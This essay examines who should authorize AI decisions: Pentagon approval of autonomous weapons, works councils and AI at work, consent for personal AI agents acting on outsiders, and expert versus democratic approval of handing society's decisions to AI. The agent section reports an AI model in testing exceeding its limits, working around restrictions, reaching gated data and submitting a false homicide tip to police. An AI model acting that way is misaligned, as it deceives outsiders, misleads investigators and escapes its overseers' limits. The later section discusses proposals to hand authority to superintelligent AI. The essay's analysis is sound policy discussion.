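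The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither the Washington ruling nor the California ruling decided who should set limits on autonomous weapons. For now, the two rulings leave a supplier free to refuse and the Pentagon free to exclude it, but the California ruling holds that the government may not punish a company for criticising it.

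Trump's June memorandum is meant to prevent a repeat. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss a memorandum that makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for outside regulators.

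### Executive sign-off

The Pentagon's procedure does some things better than the arrangements at frontier AI companies. It names the officials who must approve a weapon, and they answer through the defense secretary to an elected president. If an approved weapon kills the wrong people, investigators know which officials had to sign off on it. The officials can see classified evidence that could not be presented at a public hearing, and the waiver lets them respond quickly when an enemy fields something new.

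The main weakness of the approval process is that the people who approve these weapons work for the people who want them. In August 2023 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. She had approved the revised directive that January, and her office could waive the reviews it required. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that November on the pressure this could create. The conflict has grown since. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had set near-term deadlines for establishing it. All three officials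 at each review are Hegseth's subordinates or his military colleagues.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created to report on whether weapons work, is a check within the Pentagon. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half its staff.

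Secrecy makes all this harder to correct. An enemy could exploit details of how a weapon picks its targets, so the reviews should probably stay classified, but publishing the number of approvals and waivers each year would reveal very little. Human Rights Watch has asked for transparent reviews, limited use of waivers, and national legislation. The June memorandum offers a partial model. It lets agencies make exceptions to keep working with a company they would otherwise have to drop, but each exception lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The waiver for an autonomous weapon has neither condition. Congress could add both and have the reports sent to its own committees.

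## Can an employer introduce AI decision-making without its workers' agreement?

Most employees have no vote on the software their employer buys. In some countries, however, the law gives employees a say, and courts have made companies switch off AI tools for ignoring that right.

### What the employer's rights cover

Employers usually argue that owners appoint managers to run the company and that managers choose its tools, just as a baker can buy an oven without the staff's permission.

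Owning a tool entitles a company to install it, but the company's authority to make employees follow the tool's decisions comes from their contracts. The economist Herbert Simon described employment in 1951 as an agreement to accept the employer's orders, within limits, in exchange for a wage. A warehouse worker who agreed to take orders from a shift manager has probably also agreed to follow a schedule that a program drew up and the manager handed out. It is much less clear that she agreed to let a program score her work and end her contract. German law also requires an employer giving instructions to weigh the employee's interests as well as its own. In most of the United States an employer can dismiss people for almost any reason, so the contract seldom prevents it from letting software choose whom to dismiss.

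Company law also limits what managers may hand over to AI, but mainly to protect the company and its investors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board must manage the business or direct those who do. Directors may delegate a great deal and rely in good faith on expert advice, but each director must be a human being. German law has the same requirement for managing directors, and British directors must exercise independent judgment. A board can therefore let an AI set prices or shifts, but cannot replace itself with one. These rules give little help to a worker whom an AI has dismissed.

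### Four kinds of say

| Form | What the employer must do first | What happens if workers object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell them about the system | The employer can go ahead | EU AI Act |
| Consultation | Explain the plan, wait for their opinion and answer it | The employer can go ahead after answering | French works councils |
| Co-determination | Reach an agreement | Neither side may act alone, and a board with a neutral chair settles the dispute | German works councils |
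| Bargaining | Negotiate with a union | Workers can strike; the employer may be free to act once talks fail | Hollywood writers |

Only co-determination makes workers' representatives full authorizers, because the employer may not start without their agreement or a ruling that replaces it. A strong enough union can win the same power by contract.

### How a German works council decides

Employees in a German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there whether or not they belong to a union. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have one, though those that do are mostly the larger ones.

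The employer must tell the works council about a planned AI system early and discuss its effects on staff. A 2021 reform added AI explicitly to this duty. It also established that a council needs an expert when it has to assess an AI system, so the employer, who pays for the expert, can no longer argue that one is unnecessary.

The council's strongest right comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which covers technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied it to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, from CMS, a law firm that advises employers, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot taking meeting minutes, which can be used to monitor people because they record who said what. The court's test covers nearly all AI tools used at work.

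The council must also agree to any guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, and since 2021 the law has explicitly included guidelines drawn up by an AI. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a tool that filters employees for redundancy would need agreement as a selection guideline, but an assistant that drafts text typically would not.

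If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The chair votes only if the first vote produces no majority. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, so the council does not have an absolute veto. An employer that skips the procedure risks an injunction, and Covington warns that a court may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

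The weakness of this arrangement is that the council's power depends on whether the AI is used for monitoring or selection, not on how much it decides. If a company replaces a whole department with AI agents, the council can force it to compensate the people who lose their jobs, but not to keep them. The council therefore has more power over software that takes meeting minutes than over software that replaces workers. According to a Bundestag paper calling for wider rights, councils often have only information or consultation rights on central questions about the future.

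### A private account in Hamburg

The Hamburg Labour Court set an early limit on co-determination in January 2024. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global manufacturer of medical technology let staff choose to use ChatGPT at work, through private accounts they paid for themselves, and published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for an interim order to withdraw the guidelines and ban the tools.

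The court refused, holding that the guidelines concerned only how people did their work, which an employer may regulate alone. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) lists the other main reasons, including that the company had not installed ChatGPT on its devices and that employees used their own accounts. The employer therefore had no records it could use to monitor them.

The ruling is consistent with a right based on monitoring, but it has the odd effect that a company needs the council's agreement if it buys proper licences and keeps its data under control, and may not need it if it leaves staff to paste their work into personal accounts. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), advice from an employers' association, treats Hamburg as an exception and tells members that AI usually needs agreement if it could monitor staff, even in theory.

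### Pilots and replacements in France

French works councils have a weaker right that applies to more systems. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the council before introducing new technology.

A company presented several AI applications to its council in January 2024 and began using them before the council gave its opinion. It argued that it was only trying the tools out. In February 2025 the Nanterre court rejected this argument because the staff concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, so the pilot was a first stage of the rollout. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation was complete, set a penalty of €1,000 for each breach and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages.

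A second Nanterre case is closer to the gradual expansion in the benefits office. CS Group, an information systems company, had software in two of its business units that helped staff record their skills and produce CVs. When the licence ran out, the company planned to give all its staff two new programs. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) records the company's defence that the old software already used AI. The judge accepted this and found that the new functions did not go substantially beyond the old ones. But managers planned to use the data in annual appraisals, in assigning people to projects and in choosing their training, and they had told the council that adoption would be "inevitable". The judge suspended the rollout until the company had consulted the council, with a penalty of €500 a day. An AI system can gain authority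 without any change in its software if an employer starts using its output for more important decisions. This ruling is a good model for other regulators because the judge looked for changes in how the output would be used.

Twelve days later, a Paris court allowed a Copilot trial to proceed without consultation. The trial was to last four months and involved only volunteers, and the court found no specific effect on anyone's job. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* adds that a council could fairly demand consultation if such a trial went on so long that its outcome was already decided.

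In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled in a case about a media company that had issued a policy on tools such as ChatGPT and put an AI editorial assistant on its intranet. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court found that a technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere, and that employees' earlier use of AI on their own initiative did not excuse the company from consulting its workers' council. The court suspended the tools until the consultation was over.

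Consultation still leaves the decision with the employer. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered Infopro Digital, a trade magazine publisher, to suspend its generative AI tools and consult two councils. Their expert found that the company had told staff too little and had not trained them, and both councils gave unfavourable opinions. Management then reopened the tools and promised only a training plan, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d’intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the staff representatives' own account. The councils had obtained two expert reports and a delay of several months.

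### European rules on being managed by software

The EU's AI Act gives workers weaker rights than French law does. An employer must inform the workers' representatives and the employees concerned before using a high-risk system at work, such as one used to recruit, promote, dismiss or evaluate people. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027. The Act also bans AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and a works council cannot waive the ban.

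The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU do so (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, set their pay and fire them. Under the directive, software may still assign jobs and help set pay, but only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. The worker can demand a written explanation and a human review, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks.

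The directive also tries to prevent human reviewers from simply approving whatever the software proposes. Platforms must give the staff who oversee the software the training and authority to override it, and may not punish them for doing so. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the representatives' expert.

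EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, including Italy, Slovakia and Estonia (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). In the other countries, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive also does not cover ordinary warehouses or call centres, where the same software may manage people just as closely.

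### Bargaining without a right to be asked

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions, but not over decisions at the core of running the business. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its final offer. About 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. American workers' say over AI therefore depends mostly on whether they can afford to strike.

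Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, which was partly over AI. Under the resulting agreement, studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit. They cannot require a writer to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give a writer was generated by it. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent, so either side can refuse. The agreement did not settle whether studios may train AI on existing scripts. Because the protections were part of a contract, the guild had to negotiate them again when it expired on May 1, 2026. A German works council does not have to renegotiate its rights under section 87 every three years.

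State legislators have tried to protect workers who have no union. California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" Act, SB 7, in September 2025. It would have required employers to give notice before using automated systems in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month as too broad. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and prohibits uses that discriminate. The California bill would not have let workers approve or refuse a system, and the Illinois law does not.

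### Does a say for workers slow companies down?

CMS's *Labour and employment law 2026* (2026) says that co-determination in Germany regularly causes significant delays to new software and that some companies give up on digital projects because of it, but it gives no figures. In July 2026 the governing coalition promised to make software quicker to introduce "in line with" works councils' rights, and it asked employers and unions for proposals by mid-October (Section 20 of its programme). They failed to agree on the role of co-determination, and their joint paper covers the opportunities of AI but not this issue (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

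In France, consulting the works council can delay a project by a month, or by two if the council hires an expert, according to Mondaq. CS Group's council asked for a consultation on September 17, 2025, and the company was still in court more than four months later, so agreeing to the consultation at the start would probably have been quicker.

Economists have a more general worry, called hold-up. Once a company has paid for equipment, workers with a say can demand a larger share of the returns, so the company may invest less in the first place. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in 2021 using a German reform. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, and most founded later did not. They compared companies founded before and after that date and found no effect on wages and, if anything, more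 investment where workers had seats. A study of Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers representation in companies with at least 150 employees, found slightly higher productivity and at most small improvements in job quality.

These studies are well designed because a date or a size threshold decided which companies had to comply. They weaken the claim that giving workers a voice scares off investment. But they cover representation on company boards and similar bodies, long before modern AI, and workers with a minority of board seats cannot hold up a particular program. Nobody has run a comparable test on works councils and AI, so the delay employers complain of may be real even if its cost over several years is small. The Finnish researchers concluded that representation mostly helped workers and employers share information, which would be valuable with AI because staff are often the first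 to learn where a system goes wrong.

### Whom a works council can speak for

Workers have their strongest claim to a say when the AI manages them. The employer's authority rests on their agreement, and a system that scores, disciplines or dismisses them changes what they agreed to. Asking each employee separately is not enough, because someone who needs the wage can hardly refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt raise this objection to consent without a reasonable alternative. A collective agreement is better evidence of consent, since the representatives can hire an expert and refuse without individual workers risking their jobs. It still binds the minority who voted for other representatives, much as a law does.

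Job applicants have no such representatives. French law requires an employer to consult the council about tools that monitor employees but only to inform it about tools that help choose between applicants. In Germany the council has a real say over hiring criteria, but it represents existing employees, who may prefer criteria that favour internal candidates or may not care how the software treats outside applicants. Applicants have to rely on discrimination law and on general rules such as the EU's limits on automated decisions.

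Customers are in a similar position. Suppose an insurer wants an AI to reject claims without a human check. Its works council could negotiate over how the system records the staff's work, and might accept the system in exchange for a promise of no redundancies. That would be a good bargain for the staff, but it would settle nothing for the policyholders, because neither side has the authority to trade away their claims. The council could still help policyholders by demanding to see the error rates, since the employees who answer the phone will be the first to hear about wrong refusals.

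## Can one user's consent cover what an AI agent does to other people?

Policyholders at least have a contract with their insurer, whereas people affected by a personal AI agent often have no connection with anyone involved. Such an agent carries out multi-step tasks for its user and can read mail, browse the web, fill in forms and buy things. The user's click on "allow" is usually the only permission anyone gives.

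The argument that one user's consent is enough is mostly sound. A person may write to a friend, haggle over a car or complain about a builder without asking anybody. She may normally have someone else do anything she may do herself, and an old legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts himself. If she tells an agent to do something she is free to do, the act is hers and needs nobody else's permission. This argument works only if she knows what she is agreeing to, the right is hers, and it makes no moral difference that an agent acts in her place.

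### From filing to publishing

Suppose she asks the agent to sort the ten thousand files on her laptop. A mistake would waste an afternoon of her time, and she could have paid a student to do the same job, so her consent is enough. However, the files include her mother's medical letters and a colleague's salary. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, she is giving these to a company, which she may have no right to do. An agent that runs entirely on the laptop avoids this problem.

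Next she lets it answer her messages. Confirming a lunch is harmless. Then a friend writes that his marriage is ending, and the agent sends back three warm paragraphs that she never sees. The reply leads him to believe that she has read his letter. She was free to reply warmly or not at all, but she had no right to deceive him, whether through the agent or by having her brother answer in her name. Her consent was also thin, because when she agreed in March to "answer my mail", she had no idea what would arrive in June.

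A user's permission is probably enough for an AI agent to negotiate with a stranger over a used car, if the seller knows he is dealing with an AI and someone is bound by what it promises. The seller has no right to a weak opponent and can walk away, and people routinely conceal their top price. Neither the user nor the agent may invent a cheaper offer from another seller.

Publishing is much riskier. A user might ask her agent to publish a post naming a builder who left her kitchen half finished. She may describe what happened and say what she thinks of him. She has no right to publish damaging falsehoods, so her permission cannot cover the agent falsely adding that he cheated other customers. If she had made up that claim herself, she would have known it was false. When the agent makes it up, she doesn't know, and defamation cases often depend on what the publisher knew or should have checked.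 The easy remedy is for the agent to draft the post and let her read and publish it.

### A million harmless agents

Some acts are harmless only because people do them rarely. Suppose a clinic lists cancelled appointments on its website. If a million patients who want an earlier slot each check twice a day, the site gets about 23 visits a second. If each patient instead has an agent that checks every ten seconds, the site gets 100,000 visits a second and probably goes down, even though no single patient's agent makes a difference.

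The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together the presses leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a group of acts that together cause harm. On that view, no patient can excuse their own part by saying that its effect is too small to notice, although it seems harsh to blame someone who has no idea how many others are running the same program.

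The clinic also never meant her right to look at the page to cover this. It opened the page to everyone on the unstated assumption that looking takes a person's time. Free samples, planning objections and appeals against parking fines rest on much the same assumption. Similarly, the benefits office relied on a power to refuse claims that the legislature had granted with human officials in mind.

Only the developer can both see the total traffic from its agents and change it. If its agents check clinic websites every ten seconds by default, that default is in effect a policy towards every clinic in the country, and no user chose it. When several developers' agents use the same site, each developer sees only its own share of the traffic.

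### Agency law and the airline's chatbot

The law of agency determines who is bound when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent may act, whatever the principal told the agent in private. If a gallery owner forbids his assistant to go below $5,000 and she sells a print over the counter for $4,000, the buyer can usually keep it.

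Software is not an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential American summary of agency law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The user may still be bound at least as firmly as by a human agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The car seller may therefore be able to hold the user to an offer above her secret limit. This protects the seller from a loss, but it does not mean that she authorized the offer.

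An agent's authority comes from the principal, so a tenant cannot authorize an estate agent to sell the flat. Human agents are also personally liable for wrongs they commit on instructions, so an assistant told to slander a competitor has her own reason to refuse. An AI agent can be trained to refuse, but it isn't personally liable if it obeys.

Air Canada tried to escape liability by treating its chatbot as a separate agent. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused because another page of the same site ruled out applications after travel.

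In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers need not check one part of a site against another. On February 14, he ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so judges need not follow it.

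Rivers relied on the duty to take reasonable care with statements that customers depend on. He did not have to decide whether a chatbot can bind an airline to a fare it never offered. The case was also fairly easy because the company had put the program on its own site, whereas a customer brings a personal agent to the company.

### Amazon's refusal and the customer's permission

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow this, and said so again afterward. Comet did not send Amazon the label that identifies a visitor as an AI agent, which Amazon could have used to block it.

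Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The following March a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that it entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. There was some precedent for treating the customer's permission as insufficient. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company called Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, although Facebook's users had agreed.

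The Ninth Circuit put the new order on hold and then cancelled it on August 4, 2026. According to its opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

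The court ruled for Perplexity because it found that Perplexity itself did not enter Amazon's computers, so it never weighed the customer's permission against Amazon's refusal. The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, and sent the case back to the trial court. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who has accepted terms that forbid agents cannot give the Assistant a right she has given up, though breaking those terms would normally be a breach of contract, not a crime.

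The ruling may cause problems for users, because if the agent's acts are the user's, its mistakes may be too. The law firm Shumaker points out that many statutes depend on what a person knows or intends, and that courts may have to work out whose knowledge and intent lie behind an agent's acts. For example, a user who typed "find me the cheapest one" may have intended little of what the agent then did.

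### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Amazon could at least object and sue. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which the outsiders did not know that anything had happened. During the company's tests and internal work, Claude ran commands on a server, reached data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

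One form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed in the tip form to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description.

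The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it on October 7, almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They called the delay unacceptable and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic judged that every case it had found had minimal real-world impact, and notified each agency. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

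Anthropic was both developer and user here, and no ordinary user will ever know as much about Claude. It had the right to test its own model, but not on other people's murder case. The public tip form did not give it permission, because the police had invited people with information. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. A person who sent the same words would probably have committed this crime, but it seems that nobody did here, because no human knew about the tip.

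Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged that this did not rule out submitting forms. The prohibitions mostly named kinds of action, and the harm came from what the model said while doing something permitted. Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Users generally want an agent that doesn't give up easily, and outsiders bear much of the harm when it goes too far. Anthropic says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

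### Who looks after outsiders?

The developer can act first by building in limits that users cannot switch off. It could stop its agents from posing as a human in private correspondence, make them show users any claim about a named person before publishing it, and cap how often they visit a site. But users, not outsiders, choose and pay the developer, and every limit makes the product a little less useful to them. In the Philadelphia test, even a company trying to be careful left a gap. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can also remove many of its limits.

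Disclosure is less of a burden. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Knowing this gives the car seller most of what he needs and lets the friend with the failing marriage decide whether to keep confiding. It would also have helped the police sort the tip. Disclosure does little for people being talked about, such as the builder.

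Websites could have a right to refuse agents, but it would be hard to enforce unless agents identified themselves. The case for it is strongest for the clinic, which pays for the servers and has patients to look after. Amazon's case is more doubtful, since it sells its own AI agents and might like to keep rivals out. Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court. A reasonable compromise would let a site refuse agents if it applies the same rule to its own. But most outsiders have no website, so the right would not help the friend or the builder.

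Liability can compensate more people, but only after they have been harmed. Moffatt recovered money because the loss was easy to calculate, the company was easy to find and an inexpensive tribunal was available. A murdered man's relatives who read a false tip would have trouble putting a monetary value on the harm. When a million agents each do a tiny amount of harm, no single user is worth suing. How users and developers should share the damages is also unsettled. A sensible division would make the user liable for what she asked for and the developer liable for what she neither asked for nor could have expected.

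Most countries make drivers insure themselves against injuring strangers, because the strangers never agreed to the risk and the driver may be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance for AI agents could work the same way, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for reckless agents. But insurers would first need loss records, which hardly exist, and they are not rushing to cover these risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause to business liability policies that excludes claims arising from generative AI. One faulty update could also produce claims from every customer on the same day. Even where agents are insured, insurance only pays for harms that somebody can claim for.

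A licence lets a public body set conditions on outsiders' behalf before anyone gets hurt. Governments already license debt collectors and private investigators, who work for a client but mostly affect other people. Licensing such activities makes more sense than licensing agents in general, because the same agent might both sort files and chase debts. A licence to chase debts could require disclosure, insurance and a human who handles complaints. Everyday harms, such as the reply to the grieving friend, would remain outside any licensing scheme, as would agents run from another country.

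## Should experts or voters approve a handover to AI?

A legislature could reasonably let a regulator license AI agents that collect debts. Handing society's larger decisions to AI is a much bigger step, and in November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether it should happen at all.

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any person) instead of fighting to keep control. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and the employees were also unnamed. The talk of losing free will came from critics. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

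In February, Amodei told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he responded to the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). This distinction is useful, but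 some tasks involve governing. An AI system that handles a benefit claim from start to finish and refuses it has completed a task and exercised power over the claimant.

Amodei's rivals made their statements before he replied, and none named Anthropic. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Altman said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all agency and control. Amodei accused unnamed executives of repeating such slogans while building the same products as everyone else. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

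OpenAI had meanwhile published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, who writes that the views are his own. The essay adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines take more and more control of companies and governing bodies. He said people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, and that he despises this belief. He admitted that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, where Jan Leike leads alignment research. Leike has disavowed the view Ball describes, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026).

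Some critics outside the companies object that the public never had a vote. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, writes that "no one voted for this" and that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects Amodei's disavowal of a handover, citing his writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds the disavowal consistent with what Amodei has said in public for years, but thinks no company has a workable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence.

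Amodei has not settled which democratic processes he means. As Lovely recounts, he suggested in February that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that some joint oversight by democratically elected governments might be the right direction, and that it would take years.

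### Knowing better

The argument for letting experts approve a handover begins with the claim that some answers are better than others, whoever gives them. For example, an AI system in charge of a power grid will either keep the lights on or it won't. The second claim is that a few people can judge the answers more reliably than everyone else because they have trained and tested such systems. On this view, those people should therefore decide.

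The blogger Scott Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably wanted what was good for them, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. "Our" would presumably refer to the few people able to run the tests. Teslo (2026) quotes him in *Handing over humanity* but doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

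The philosopher David Estlund largely grants the claims about truth and knowledge but denies that they give experts the authority to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He holds that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Any test that selects the wise may also select for some bias that comes with their wisdom.

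AI experts may be biased toward a handover. Most people with deep knowledge of frontier models chose to build them, and many own shares in the companies. They could be right about how a model will behave and still want the handover much more than the public does.

Estlund does not treat competence as irrelevant, however. He thinks democratic decisions bind people partly because voting, with discussion beforehand, tends to do better than chance. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict has force that a well-informed bystander's opinion lacks, but only because trials are a decent way of finding the truth. A vote on AI by people who knew nothing about it would therefore carry less authority, even on Estlund's view. (Raz, by contrast, could let expertise ground authority directly, where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself.)

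### Dahl and the bomb

The political scientist Robert Dahl saw the same problem in the control of nuclear weapons. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that a few officials and strategists had come to make the decisions on which everyone's survival depended, and that the public had in effect given up judging those decisions. He called this kind of rule guardianship, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*.

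Dahl argued that to deserve their power, guardians would have to understand what is good for people, want to bring it about, and know how. A missile expert has at best part of the know-how. Whether to threaten an enemy's cities, or how much risk of war to accept for the sake of deterrence, is a moral choice, and technical training doesn't give anyone special skill at making it. There is also no agreed way to identify people with superior moral knowledge or to keep them virtuous once they are in power.

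He also distinguished guardianship from delegation. A patient who follows her doctor's advice keeps control of her life, because she can ask for reasons, refuse treatment or find another doctor. Citizens can rely on experts in the same way if they keep the final say over which matters to delegate and can take those matters back.

The argument against leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts also applies well to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a model fails, but engineering can't settle whether curing cancer ten years sooner is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The case for expert control may be weaker for AI, because the officials who controlled nuclear weapons at least worked for an elected president.

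Dahl thought that existing democratic institutions had failed to control nuclear weapons, and that simply putting the questions to an uninformed public would not fix this. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would study one issue for about a year with help from experts and then announce their conclusions. It would supplement elected bodies rather than replace them.

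### What democracies already leave to experts

Dahl's worry about uninformed voters is also the best argument for leaving the decision to experts. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 that ignorance can be rational because a single vote almost never decides an election and studying the issues takes time. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares uninformed voters to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The jury wrongs the man, and Brennan thinks an electorate that decides high-stakes questions incompetently wrongs the people it governs. The worry applies to AI because the issue seldom decides votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last on a list of 13 issues that they cared about.

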